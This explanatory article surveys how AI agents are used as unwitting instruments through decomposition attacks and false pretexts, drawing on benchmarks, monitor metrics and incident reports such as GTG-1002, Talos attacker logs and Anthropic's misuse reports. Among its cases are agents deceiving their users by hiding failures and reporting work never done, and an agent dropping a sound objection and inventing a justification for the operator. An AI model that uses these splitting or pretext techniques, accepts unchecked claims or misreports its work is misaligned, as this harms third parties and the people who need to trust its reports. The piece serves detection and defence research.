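# Detecting when an AI agent is an unwitting instrument in someone else's harmful plan

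## What has to be detected

An AI agent can help carry out a harmful plan without recognising it. The person behind the plan hides it by giving the agent small steps that each look harmless, or by lying about what the steps are for. Detection means inferring the plan from the steps without blocking the many people who request the same steps for ordinary reasons.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to find out when a household will be away, book a locksmith for the address, hire a van and list some furniture for sale. A burglar needs all four things, but so does a family moving house, which wants a day when nobody is home, new locks, transport, and a buyer for furniture that won't fit in the new home. The difference is whether the person asking has any right to the house, and the assistant can't tell this from the four requests.

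### The parties and the record

The assistant in the example is an agent, a language model that repeatedly reads what has happened so far and then writes text or uses a tool. Each use of a tool, such as filling in the locksmith's booking form, is a tool call. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes how the result of a tool call joins the conversation, where the model reads it at the next step. A session is one continuous conversation or run, after which an agent without memory starts afresh. The trace is the full record of a session, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. A monitor is a separate system that reads the trace and flags suspected harm.

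The deceiver is the person or group who has the harmful plan and hides it from the agent, in this case the burglar. The deployer is the business or person who puts the agent to use and chooses its tools, permissions and users; here it might be a removals firm with an assistant in its app. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and, if it hosts the model, runs the service. An agent that advances the burglary without recognising it is an unwitting instrument. Criminal law has a much older doctrine about human go-betweens in this position.

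These parties don't have the same view of events. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) say the most important difference is that the agent starts each session with nothing from the last one, while the person directing it keeps everything.

### The decomposition attack

Splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look acceptable is a decomposition attack. Write $h$ for the harmful goal and $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ for the requests. In the notation of Pramod and colleagues, two things must hold:

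$$\bigcup_{i} q_i \models h \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The requests can accomplish $h$ together but not individually. In the burglary, $k$ is four, and hiring a van is not enough to get someone into a house. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets a model to produce something forbidden, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that in a decomposition attack no individual answer has to break any rule.

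Researchers who build tests add conditions. Sun and colleagues admit a task only if the service refuses a direct request for the whole thing, the attacker's own local model can't do it without the service, and that local model can split it into several requests that a filter ought to allow when it sees each alone. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sets similar criteria for DecompBench, a collection of 253 harmful tasks for agents working with databases, messaging systems and the like, and also requires that the steps depend on one another. Requiring that the attacker need the service excludes tasks where deceiving it gains nothing, such as the burglary, since a burglar can call a locksmith himself.

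How harmless the pieces of a harmful plan look depends on how detailed they are. Adding a row to a database is neutral, but Kothamasu and colleagues note that a filter readily refuses a request to add a backdated row to an audit log. They tested each of their own pieces in isolation on three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. Each model labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the pieces as safe.

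A matched control is a harmless request for the same thing that a step of an attack asks for, as the family's locksmith booking is for the burglar's. Sun and colleagues gathered 11,393 matched controls to set against 91 harmful tasks. Their model assumes that an innocent user never collects all the pieces of a task, so whoever holds the full set is the attacker. That works for something like a phishing kit, which is suspect in almost anyone's hands, but not for the house, because the family holds all four pieces too. A monitor that reads every request from both parties still can't tell whose house it is. Putting the pieces together is therefore enough to detect some plans, but detecting others requires checking a claim about the world.

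### Splitting the task and lying about its purpose

The burglar can deceive the agent in two ways. He can make the four requests in four separate sessions and explain nothing, or he can make all four in one session and say that he is moving house. In the second case, the agent sees every request but is given a false reason for them. The burglar can easily combine the two methods by splitting up the requests and giving a small, innocent explanation for each. Experiments often vary one method while holding the other fixed.

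One study that varies the stated purpose of a request is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Mai and colleagues gave fourteen models twelve fixed prompts for each of several fraud scenarios. One set of prompts stated a criminal purpose, and the other asked for the same information under an innocent one, such as research or fiction. On a six-level scale where 1 is a refusal, the innocent purpose raised the predicted score for ready-to-use material by 0.86 points on average, and the score for gathering information by 1.20. Both sets split the task in the same way, so these differences show the effect of the stated purpose, although Mai and colleagues present them as evidence that decomposition works. Most of the answers were little use to a criminal, with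 88.5% across all conditions scoring 1 or 2 for ready-to-use material.

Isak and Dressman instead varied how far apart the steps were. They gave nine models the steps of two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary weapon, in three ways. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the steps in one prompt, 26% with the steps spread over the turns of one conversation, and 37.4% with a fresh session for each step. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the steps moved apart, as one would expect if models refuse less when less of the plan is in their context. However, separation made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

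The two deceptions leave different evidence. If someone gives the agent a false purpose, somebody can check that claim, for example by finding out whether this person is moving out of this house. If someone only splits the task across sessions, there may be no false statement to check, and the missing evidence is in the other sessions.

### Complicit, hijacked and self-directed agents

An agent can take part in harm in other ways, and the remedies differ.

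A model that recognises the harm and complies anyway is the hardest case to tell apart from an unwitting instrument. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They wrote 115 tasks, each in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. They took the ambiguous prompts that a model had answered unsafely, showed it each prompt again without its answer, and asked whether the right response was unrestricted help, limited help or a refusal. If the model chose unrestricted help, it had failed to detect the risk; if it chose either of the others, it could evidently see the risk but had failed to act on it. Both failures were common across the twenty models, though GPT-5.4's were more often of the second kind. The method is indirect, because the judgement a model gives when asked may have played no part in its original answer. The study also used single prompts,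 so it provides little evidence about agents partway through a long job.

Mai and colleagues saw something similar in models that third parties had retrained to remove their refusals. In a romance-scam test, one of these models supplied backstories for dating profiles and advised the user to be authentic and honest. Better information about the user's purpose would make little difference to a model like that, though it might be all that an unwitting agent lacks.

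In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from the user. Suppose the locksmith's website contains a hidden instruction to forward the family's calendar to a stranger. Here the user is honest and is also the victim. A monitor can look for the attacker's instruction in the trace, whereas a deceiver's requests may contain nothing improper.

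Agents can also misbehave without anyone prompting them to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks around obstacles such as broken tools. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, they describe agents that hide their failures and take actions nobody requested without reporting them. In the house example, the agent can't reach a locksmith and reports a booking it never made. AI control research prepares for a more serious version, in which the agent works against the people who run it. The monitors developed in that field therefore treat the agent as the source of danger. When the agent is an unwitting instrument, the danger comes from the user, and the agent may be able to help detect it.

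### How the idea developed

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) made this argument before most agents existed. It describes a hypothetical user who wants ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and who asks for its component functions in separate conversations. Each function has ordinary uses, and a filter that judges one text at a time has no access to the other pieces or to how they fit together. The paper calls these requests mosaic prompts. A footnote cites the same trick in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots, all forbidden to harm humans, each perform an innocent-looking part of a poisoning. The paper is theoretical, and it acknowledges that the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them.

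Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observed that the pieces needn't all come from one model. Many harmful tasks have a hard but harmless part, which a strong model with good safeguards will do, and an easy but harmful part, which a weak model with poor safeguards will do. They tested this on 300 requests for working code with a deliberate security flaw, with GPT-4 as the judge. The strong model wrote only ordinary, secure code. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded on about 3% or less of the requests alone, and on 43% together. When Llama 2 70B did both halves of the split task, it also succeeded on only about 3%, so the gain came from combining the models. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded on 24% alone and 50% with help from Opus.

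A month later Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, introduced the name "decomposition attack" and automated the procedure. An attacking model writes innocent-looking sub-questions, puts them to the target model, and uses the answers to work out the question it couldn't ask. Their point was partly about measurement. A jailbreaker wants a forbidden output, so a tester can count forbidden outputs. Somebody who only wants to know something doesn't care whether any single output is forbidden. They proposed to measure how far the attacking model's probability for the correct answer rises:

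$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The factor in front gives more weight to increases that end near certainty. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as one from 0.001 to 0.009, even though both are ninefold. On hazardous biology questions, with Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.95 on this measure, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak, and triggered the safety filter less often.

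Stronger refusals have since made direct requests much less useful to attackers, but have not done the same for split requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses fifty biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. The best jailbreak raised that to 19%, and two versions of decomposition raised it to 45% and 51%. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of those scores. Developers have reported cases of this outside laboratories, some involving fraudulent job applicants, but *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) notes that estimating how common they are would require private logs from live services.

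### The measures

Suppose the removals firm's assistant handles 10,000 sessions, and burglars use 100 of them to prepare break-ins. A monitor reads all 10,000 sessions. These numbers are invented.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 179, or only 45%, so more than half of the people under suspicion have done nothing wrong.

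Precision depends heavily on how rare the harm is. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless sessions, the same monitor would flag 80 of the harmful sessions and about one of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. The F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, also depends on how rare the harm is. Pramod and colleagues avoid it for this reason and instead report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. Even that limit is high for a live service, since it would permit up to 989 false alarms in the table's example.

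It also matters which harmless users are flagged. If the 99 wrongly flagged sessions were all the sessions from families moving house that week, the false-positive rate would still be 1% overall, but 100% among the people who most resemble burglars. Sun and colleagues therefore set separate limits, allowing a defence to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of unrelated requests.

Most monitors give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested, which judged the combined purpose of the tasks in a conversation, had an AUC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks but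 only 0.52 on prompt injections, so its success on the first problem did not carry over to the second.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the deceiver obtains what the harmful plan needs. It can differ from 100% minus recall. If ten of the 80 flags in the table came after the locksmith had opened the door, and five of the 20 unflagged burglaries failed because the agent booked the wrong address, then ten flagged and 15 unflagged attempts succeeded, or 25 of 100.

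Published success rates need to be compared carefully because researchers define success differently. Sun and colleagues count a success only when the attacker receives every piece the task requires. Isak and Dressman score the share of components obtained, weighting each equally, and set the threshold for success at half. An attacker who gets three of four pieces therefore fails by Sun and colleagues' measure but succeeds by Isak and Dressman's.

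## What recorded cases reveal

In a real case, someone has to reconstruct the harmful plan afterwards from whatever evidence survives, whereas researchers who test agents write the plan themselves and know exactly what the agent is missing. For each case, it is worth establishing what the deceiver told the agent, what the agent did, which signs of the plan were visible and when, and who detected the plan. Most of the evidence comes from developers investigating accounts on their own services and from security firms that find logs attackers have left exposed.

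### The GTG-1002 campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

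The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Companies do hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems, and honest testers need many of the same scans and attack code as spies. The operators' software also split the work into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. Anthropic says that each task looked legitimate in isolation.

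Anthropic's account is less clear about how much of the plan any one instance of Claude could see. It says that the sub-agents had no access to the wider malicious context. But it also says that Claude orchestrated the attack by breaking it into tasks, and kept records of the complete attack so that operators could hand over to one another. If so, some instances probably had most of the plan in their context, and only the cover story made it look like a test.

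Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours in a database, extracting password hashes, creating a hidden account for later access and sorting the data by intelligence value.

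That last step is hard to reconcile with the cover story, since someone who only wants to show that a database is exposed has little reason to rank its contents for a spy. The trace contained this evidence against the story while the operation was still running, but Anthropic instead attributes the eventual detection to the sustained nature of the attack. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

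Claude also hindered the operators by accident. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the report when it appeared, and it gives them little to check. It names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate based on the pace and volume of requests. It measures effort, so a ten-minute decision to attack counts for far less than the four hours of scanning before it. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, has added the campaign to it but attributes the campaign more cautiously, to an actor with a "likely China nexus". MITRE's entry appears to rest largely on Anthropic's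 account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would probably not have singled out GTG-1002. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 techniques, above the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (r = 0.27). Guru, Moix and Klein think GTG-1002 stood out because it used an agent to chain ordinary techniques into a whole operation.

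The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means using access to one computer to reach others on the network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Part of that difference may come from the scoring itself, which gives heavy weight to such techniques. Guru and colleagues didn't measure how many of the accounts had split their requests or lied about their purpose.

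### Logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published a study of logs that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and similar tools had left on attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, as Talos's Nick Biasini explained in the Axios article *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

Most often, the attacker deceived the agent by claiming to own the target or to have permission to test it, and the agent accepted this without evidence. Other attackers said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as a competition, although the targets included live surveillance-camera services. The agent carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions and found recordings that anyone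 could play without an account.

Some attackers split risky jobs across sessions and files. A fraudster whom Talos believes to be Russian-speaking instead used the agent's persistent memory to store a false claim that every target had already given approval. The memory file supplied this claim automatically in each new session, where a deceiver would normally have to repeat it.

Agents sometimes asked for proof. One refused to test a company's systems until the user provided the bug bounty programme's web page or a written scope for the work. But in 64 sessions from a Brazilian operator, who may have been a genuine security consultant, the agent was inconsistent. It refused to run an attack on a live website without written authorisation, yet in other sessions it accepted a bare claim of ownership and attacked passwords. It also tested passwords against an address after the operator had acknowledged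 that the address belonged to a shared hosting service, not the target.

#### The bulk-mail case

One operator spent five sessions getting an agent to build and run a bulk-mail system, and described this as cleaning a mailing list. The system sent real messages to old addresses, using a harmless-looking notice about the privacy policy of a site called Tubely. It recorded which addresses still worked, making them more valuable for later campaigns. Its database had room for tens of millions of people.

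The operator asked the agent whether the plan was legal, and at first the agent judged it well. It distinguished cleaning a company's own list from writing to strangers. It noted that the users in one dataset, named after the company BigBasket, had never signed up for Tubely, and it called the plan close to phishing. When the operator disputed the law, the agent conceded part of the argument but kept its main objection.

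The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to Tubely's own former users, and the agent dropped its objection completely. It even added an explanation the operator hadn't offered, that names like BigBasket were only labels an internal team had given to batches of exported data.

The dataset names, which the agent had been discussing shortly before, contradicted the claim. Elsewhere the operator had described the datasets as separate audiences, including 20 million BigBasket shoppers. Evidence outside the trace made the claim to have had users at least plausible, since Tubely had been a real site and Talos linked the new operation to the person who had originally registered it. But between 2009 and 2011, people had complained online that Tubely took their email contacts and sent them invitations without consent. A web search might have been enough to make the agent doubt where the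 addresses came from.

Gmail eventually limited the mail, but only because the messages' authentication signatures were broken. Talos pieced the scheme together from the logs. The case is an imperfect example of an unwitting instrument, because the agent had recognised the problem before the operator persuaded it that there wasn't one. A monitor that read only the final exchange would have seen what looked like a company writing to its own users, but with the agent's earlier objection it could have flagged that the only thing new since then was one unverified claim.

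#### The denial-of-service case

In a denial-of-service attack, many devices send traffic to a server until it is overloaded. An operator with little programming knowledge told an agent that they wanted to test a home network's protection against such attacks. The agent asked about the target, accepted the answers and built the tool. Talos identifies only one early hint, that the operator called the tests "attacks", and it is weak evidence.

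Better evidence appeared after the agent had delivered the basic tool, when the operator needed help getting it to work. The operator complained that bots weren't connecting properly, mentioned Android televisions and asked the agent to remove an authentication step. The operator seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 of these televisions. The agent began objecting at this point and continued to object, while the operator insisted that the devices were virtual machines.

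The agent became suspicious without a monitor, but too late. Refusing at the start would have meant also refusing people who really were testing their home networks. The case also suggests that evidence can arrive late because an unskilled deceiver has to ask for help when something breaks, and it is hard to get useful help without describing the real situation.

#### Hephaestus

More skilled operators can avoid this problem by building a system that handles each stage. Hephaestus is a toolkit that automates break-ins, from researching the victim to gaining lasting access. It divides the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 numbered playbooks, and Talos found that no single agent had the full objective. The operators also preferred neutral task descriptions to openly offensive ones. They used the toolkit in several campaigns over several months, and most of the successful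 break-ins that Talos found were in Southeast Asia. Talos found almost no sign that a model had refused anything.

This is the clearest example of a decomposition attack in the Talos study. It is unclear how much splitting the plan contributed, because there is no record of how the same models responded to the whole plan in one request.

A monitor would have seen similar activity in another workspace that Talos recovered, which also guided an agent through finding and testing flaws in a company's systems. Talos concluded, however, that the user was probably a legitimate bug hunter. The instructions listed the hosts that the company had authorised, the domains that were off limits and the payment for each class of flaw. A deceiver could invent a file like that, but it contains details that someone could check with the bug bounty platform, unlike a general claim to have permission.

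### Splitting and false pretexts in Anthropic's later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is a much larger collection, covering operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It comes closest to comparing open and split requests in the case of an Iranian operator who used free accounts to develop spyware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards performed less consistently when the operator broke the work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks and spread them across later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the difference is unknown, but the experiments by Isak and Dressman found a difference in the same direction.

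A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group concealed what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all of them. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. As with the denial-of-service tool, a real-world failure gave the deceivers a reason to tell the agent revealing facts.

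Other deceivers relied more on a false identity or a harmless label. Several of their stories conflicted with something else in the account's own activity:

| Story or label | What Claude was helping with | What conflicted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors for civilian biomedical work | Buying restricted goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers | The buyer's briefings to a director described how to evade European trade controls |
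| A manufacturer in the US defence sector | Specifications for an anti-torpedo system, probably for China's navy | The documents were in Chinese and sought approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer |
| Neutral criteria for assessing radio staff | Scoring journalists in the Central African Republic for a Russian influence operation | Claude had flagged the political criteria, and the operator changed only the labels |
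| A defensive tool against disinformation | An election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts and could inflate view counts |

Anthropic found the radio operation after a tip from outside investigators and the other three through its own detection and investigations. A conflict is easy to see once someone puts the two pieces of evidence together. Before that, a monitor may have only a request for a price quote or a supplier's address. Anthropic describes weapons-related procurement as particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. Connecting these requests is even harder when they come from different accounts.

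The agent had less evidence of harm in the case of a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages. Anthropic says that the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and that no exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

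That may understate what Claude could see, since the operator had told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. Still, a role-play app might give the same instructions to keep a character convincing, and its users would know they were talking to software. Whether these users knew depended on how the studio advertised the apps, which was not part of the conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a person disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

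People can be unwitting instruments on a large scale too. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal.

In a case from May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work could support vaccine development, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. But the application appeared to come from civilian researchers and listed a military institute as the site of the work. That discrepancy and the application's content led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science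 researchers covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and it warns that they are not typical misuse. We therefore can't tell from them how often people who deceive AI agents split up their work or lie about its purpose.

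### The Binance theft

In the cases so far, the deceiver used an agent to harm someone else. The hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used an AI tool that belonged to the victim. US agencies blame a North Korean group, and North Korea denies involvement.

Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports Binance's account. In June an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team detected it and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already obtained information about the development team. By September they had approached another engineer with a fake job offer. During the second interview, that engineer downloaded an assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's protection software missed. By 20 October the hackers were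 using the engineer's computer to take control of two more, and by 29 October they had reached critical wallet tools.

The AI tool enters the story on 20 October. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, said the hackers had used one of Binance's internal tools to help reach the two additional computers. He considers this the only novel element because none of the other steps required AI. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the internal tool among the means Binance identified.

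Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", which doesn't specify whether the hackers told the tool a false story or just used an engineer's access to give it commands. If they used an engineer's account, they may not have needed a story. An identity check would have confirmed that the account belonged to a real employee, so a monitor would have had to notice behaviour that was unusual for that account, such as accessing colleagues' computers.

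Binance noticed the hack because money was leaving. Almost $400 million left in the first transactions, and much more followed while the company worked out how to revoke the hackers' access. Binance has since expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour.

### Warning signs and missing cases

The cases support a short list of warning signs. Each is a reason to look more closely, but none proves anything by itself, because honest users will show some of them too.

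- A user claims ownership or permission but provides nothing that anyone could check, such as a written scope or the web page of a bug bounty programme.
- Something in the trace conflicts with the story, such as another company's name on a dataset or a live service as the target of a supposed competition.
- The agent drops an objection after a new claim or a change of label, although the work itself is the same.
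- The work goes beyond its stated purpose, as when a security test includes sorting a victim's data by intelligence value.
- Standing instructions approve every target in advance.
- Activity runs at a speed or on a scale that doesn't fit the user's account of it.
- An agent or account starts reaching computers that its normal work doesn't involve.

All these signs come from plans that somebody caught or that left logs behind. Talos could study only attackers who had exposed their files by mistake. Anthropic could study only accounts it had found, and Guru and colleagues then narrowed these to accounts with enough detail to classify. A deceiver who kept to a consistent story, split the work well and deleted the logs would be missing from all this evidence. The list may therefore describe careless deception better than deception in general. In biology, Anthropic similarly regards openly malicious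 intent as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated.

There is also little evidence about honest users. Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for misuse, so they can't provide a false-positive rate for any of these signs. Talos did encounter people who may have been doing authorised security work, but even with their logs, it had difficulty telling whether they had a client or had invented one to get past the model's safeguards.

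## Testing whether agents notice by themselves

Logs of real misuse rarely show how the agent would have responded if the deceiver had stated the plan openly. A researcher can find out by giving the same agent both the disguised plan and the openly stated one, with no outside monitor running, so that only the agent can stop the plan.

### One task delivered three ways

The burglar's four requests can reach the agent in one message, over several turns of one conversation, or each in a fresh session. If they arrive in one message, the agent has every step before it starts work. If they arrive over several turns, it has only the steps so far and may not be able to recognise the plan until near the end. If each arrives in a fresh session, it has only the current step and whatever the earlier steps left behind, such as an entry in a shared calendar.

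A single conversation is a better test than separate sessions of whether an agent puts the steps of a harmful plan together. If someone asks when a house will be empty and then has the agent book a locksmith in a fresh session, the agent has no record of the first request and can't connect the two. Testing across fresh sessions therefore measures how exposed a service is to split requests.

The single message can state the goal ("help me burgle this house") or only list the four errands. If a researcher compares a message that states the goal with errands sent separately, the difference in results reflects both hiding the goal and splitting up the errands.

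A good test also includes matched controls, such as the family's requests, which expose an agent that simply refuses everyone. They also show how much easier splitting makes the work. Whoever splits a job into steps has already done the planning, and the agent only has to follow. Suppose that splitting raises an agent's success from 5% to 60% on burglaries and from 40% to 65% on honest removals (the numbers are invented). Honest work has become 25 points easier, so only 30 of the burglar's 55 extra points come from hiding the plan. With $S$ for the success rate:

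$$\text{gain from hiding} = \left(S^{\text{harmful}}_{\text{split}} - S^{\text{harmful}}_{\text{whole}}\right) - \left(S^{\text{harmless}}_{\text{split}} - S^{\text{harmless}}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

The researcher also has to separate refusals from failures of skill. If an agent agrees to book the locksmith but gets the address wrong, its mistake stops this burglary but doesn't make the agent any safer.

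Isak and Dressman tested nine models in two scenarios and ran each of the three deliveries 20 times per model and scenario, for a total of 1,080 runs. The agent could search the web, fetch pages, save files, send email and start a server, and a second model played the attacker. The average success rate was 18.7% in one message, 26% over several turns and 37.4% across fresh sessions, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

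The single message listed the steps without stating the goal, which may be why nearly a fifth of those attempts succeeded. The higher success rate in fresh sessions therefore can't come from leaving out an admission of the goal. But in the incendiary scenario, each step had its own innocent pretext, and several unrelated pretexts in one message are a clue. Fresh sessions hide the other pretexts as well as the other steps.

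Individual models varied widely around the averages. GPT-5-mini produced a fake login page in 81.7% of its phishing runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-sol never did. GPT-5.6-sol also scored zero on every item of the incendiary scenario, regardless of how the steps were delivered. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, the two models that splitting barely affected, produced a login page in 46.7% and 30% of runs. A model whose results barely change when a task is split may therefore be resisting the task in every form or helping about equally in every form.

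Isak and Dressman say their samples are too small to rank the models. They also reached every model through GitHub Copilot, a coding service, so some of the refusals may have come from that service rather than the model. A run earned one point if the login page had no sign of being a demo, and another if the email had none. GPT-5.6-sol earned each of these points in 21.7% of phishing runs although it never produced a page or an email, so the judging model apparently awarded them for pages and emails that didn't exist. These two points are half of the four, out of eight, that a run needs to count as a success.

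### Refusing the whole and doing the parts

In 2024 a deceiver often didn't need to split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, because some agents rarely refused openly malicious requests. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, in categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires two to eight tools, all harmless imitations of real ones. GPT-4o mini refused only 22% of the tasks and Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2%, but a standard jailbreak template cut that to 16.7%.

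AgentHarm's lasting contribution is its scoring, which gives partial credit for each correct action and records refusals separately. Many earlier tests of jailbreaks measured only whether the model refused, so a model that agreed and then produced nonsense looked dangerous. Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote a harmless counterpart for every task to measure skill. The jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it didn't refuse and 82% on the harmless ones, so the jailbreak had removed refusals without making the agent less skilled.

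AgentHarm's benign counterparts to its malicious tasks can't show whether an agent recognises a hidden plan. One malicious task is to order a fake passport, and its counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate. The agent can tell the two apart from the words alone. Each run also has only one user message, so AgentHarm doesn't test plans split across several requests.

Decomposition attacks exploit a compliance gap, in that models answer the parts of a harmful request more often than the whole. This gap becomes important once models refuse most openly harmful requests. Brown and colleagues measured it on their biology questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the harmful questions when asked directly, but 48.3% of the sub-questions that a weaker model had derived from them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42%.

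The size of the gap depends partly on how Brown and colleagues chose the questions. They had GPT-4.1 produce 4,800 candidates by rewriting existing multiple-choice questions to be more dangerous. They kept those on which three strong models agreed about the answer, then those that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused, then those that two weak models usually got wrong. This left 50 biology questions. The low direct rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore partly a result of the selection, but they did not use GPT-5 to filter the questions.

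Splitting questions into sub-questions adds little when a model rarely refuses. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77.7% of the same questions right when asked directly and about 82% through sub-questions. GPT-5 left more than half of the sub-questions unanswered, so Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that wrote them, can't have disguised all of them well.

Kothamasu and colleagues found a much larger drop in refusals with agents, using tasks they had designed to be split. They catalogued 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack outlines by hand. Each outline is a graph whose arrows show which steps need the results of others. Software filled in the outlines with actions, GPT-4o turned them into task descriptions, and the researchers checked the results by hand. GPT-4o also split the 253 finished tasks into an average of six steps each.

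The agent starts a new conversation at every step, but its files and databases stay as the previous step left them. A task counts as a success only if every part of the harmful outcome, such as a particular row in a database, is in place at the end.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, split | Failed without refusing, split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
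| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
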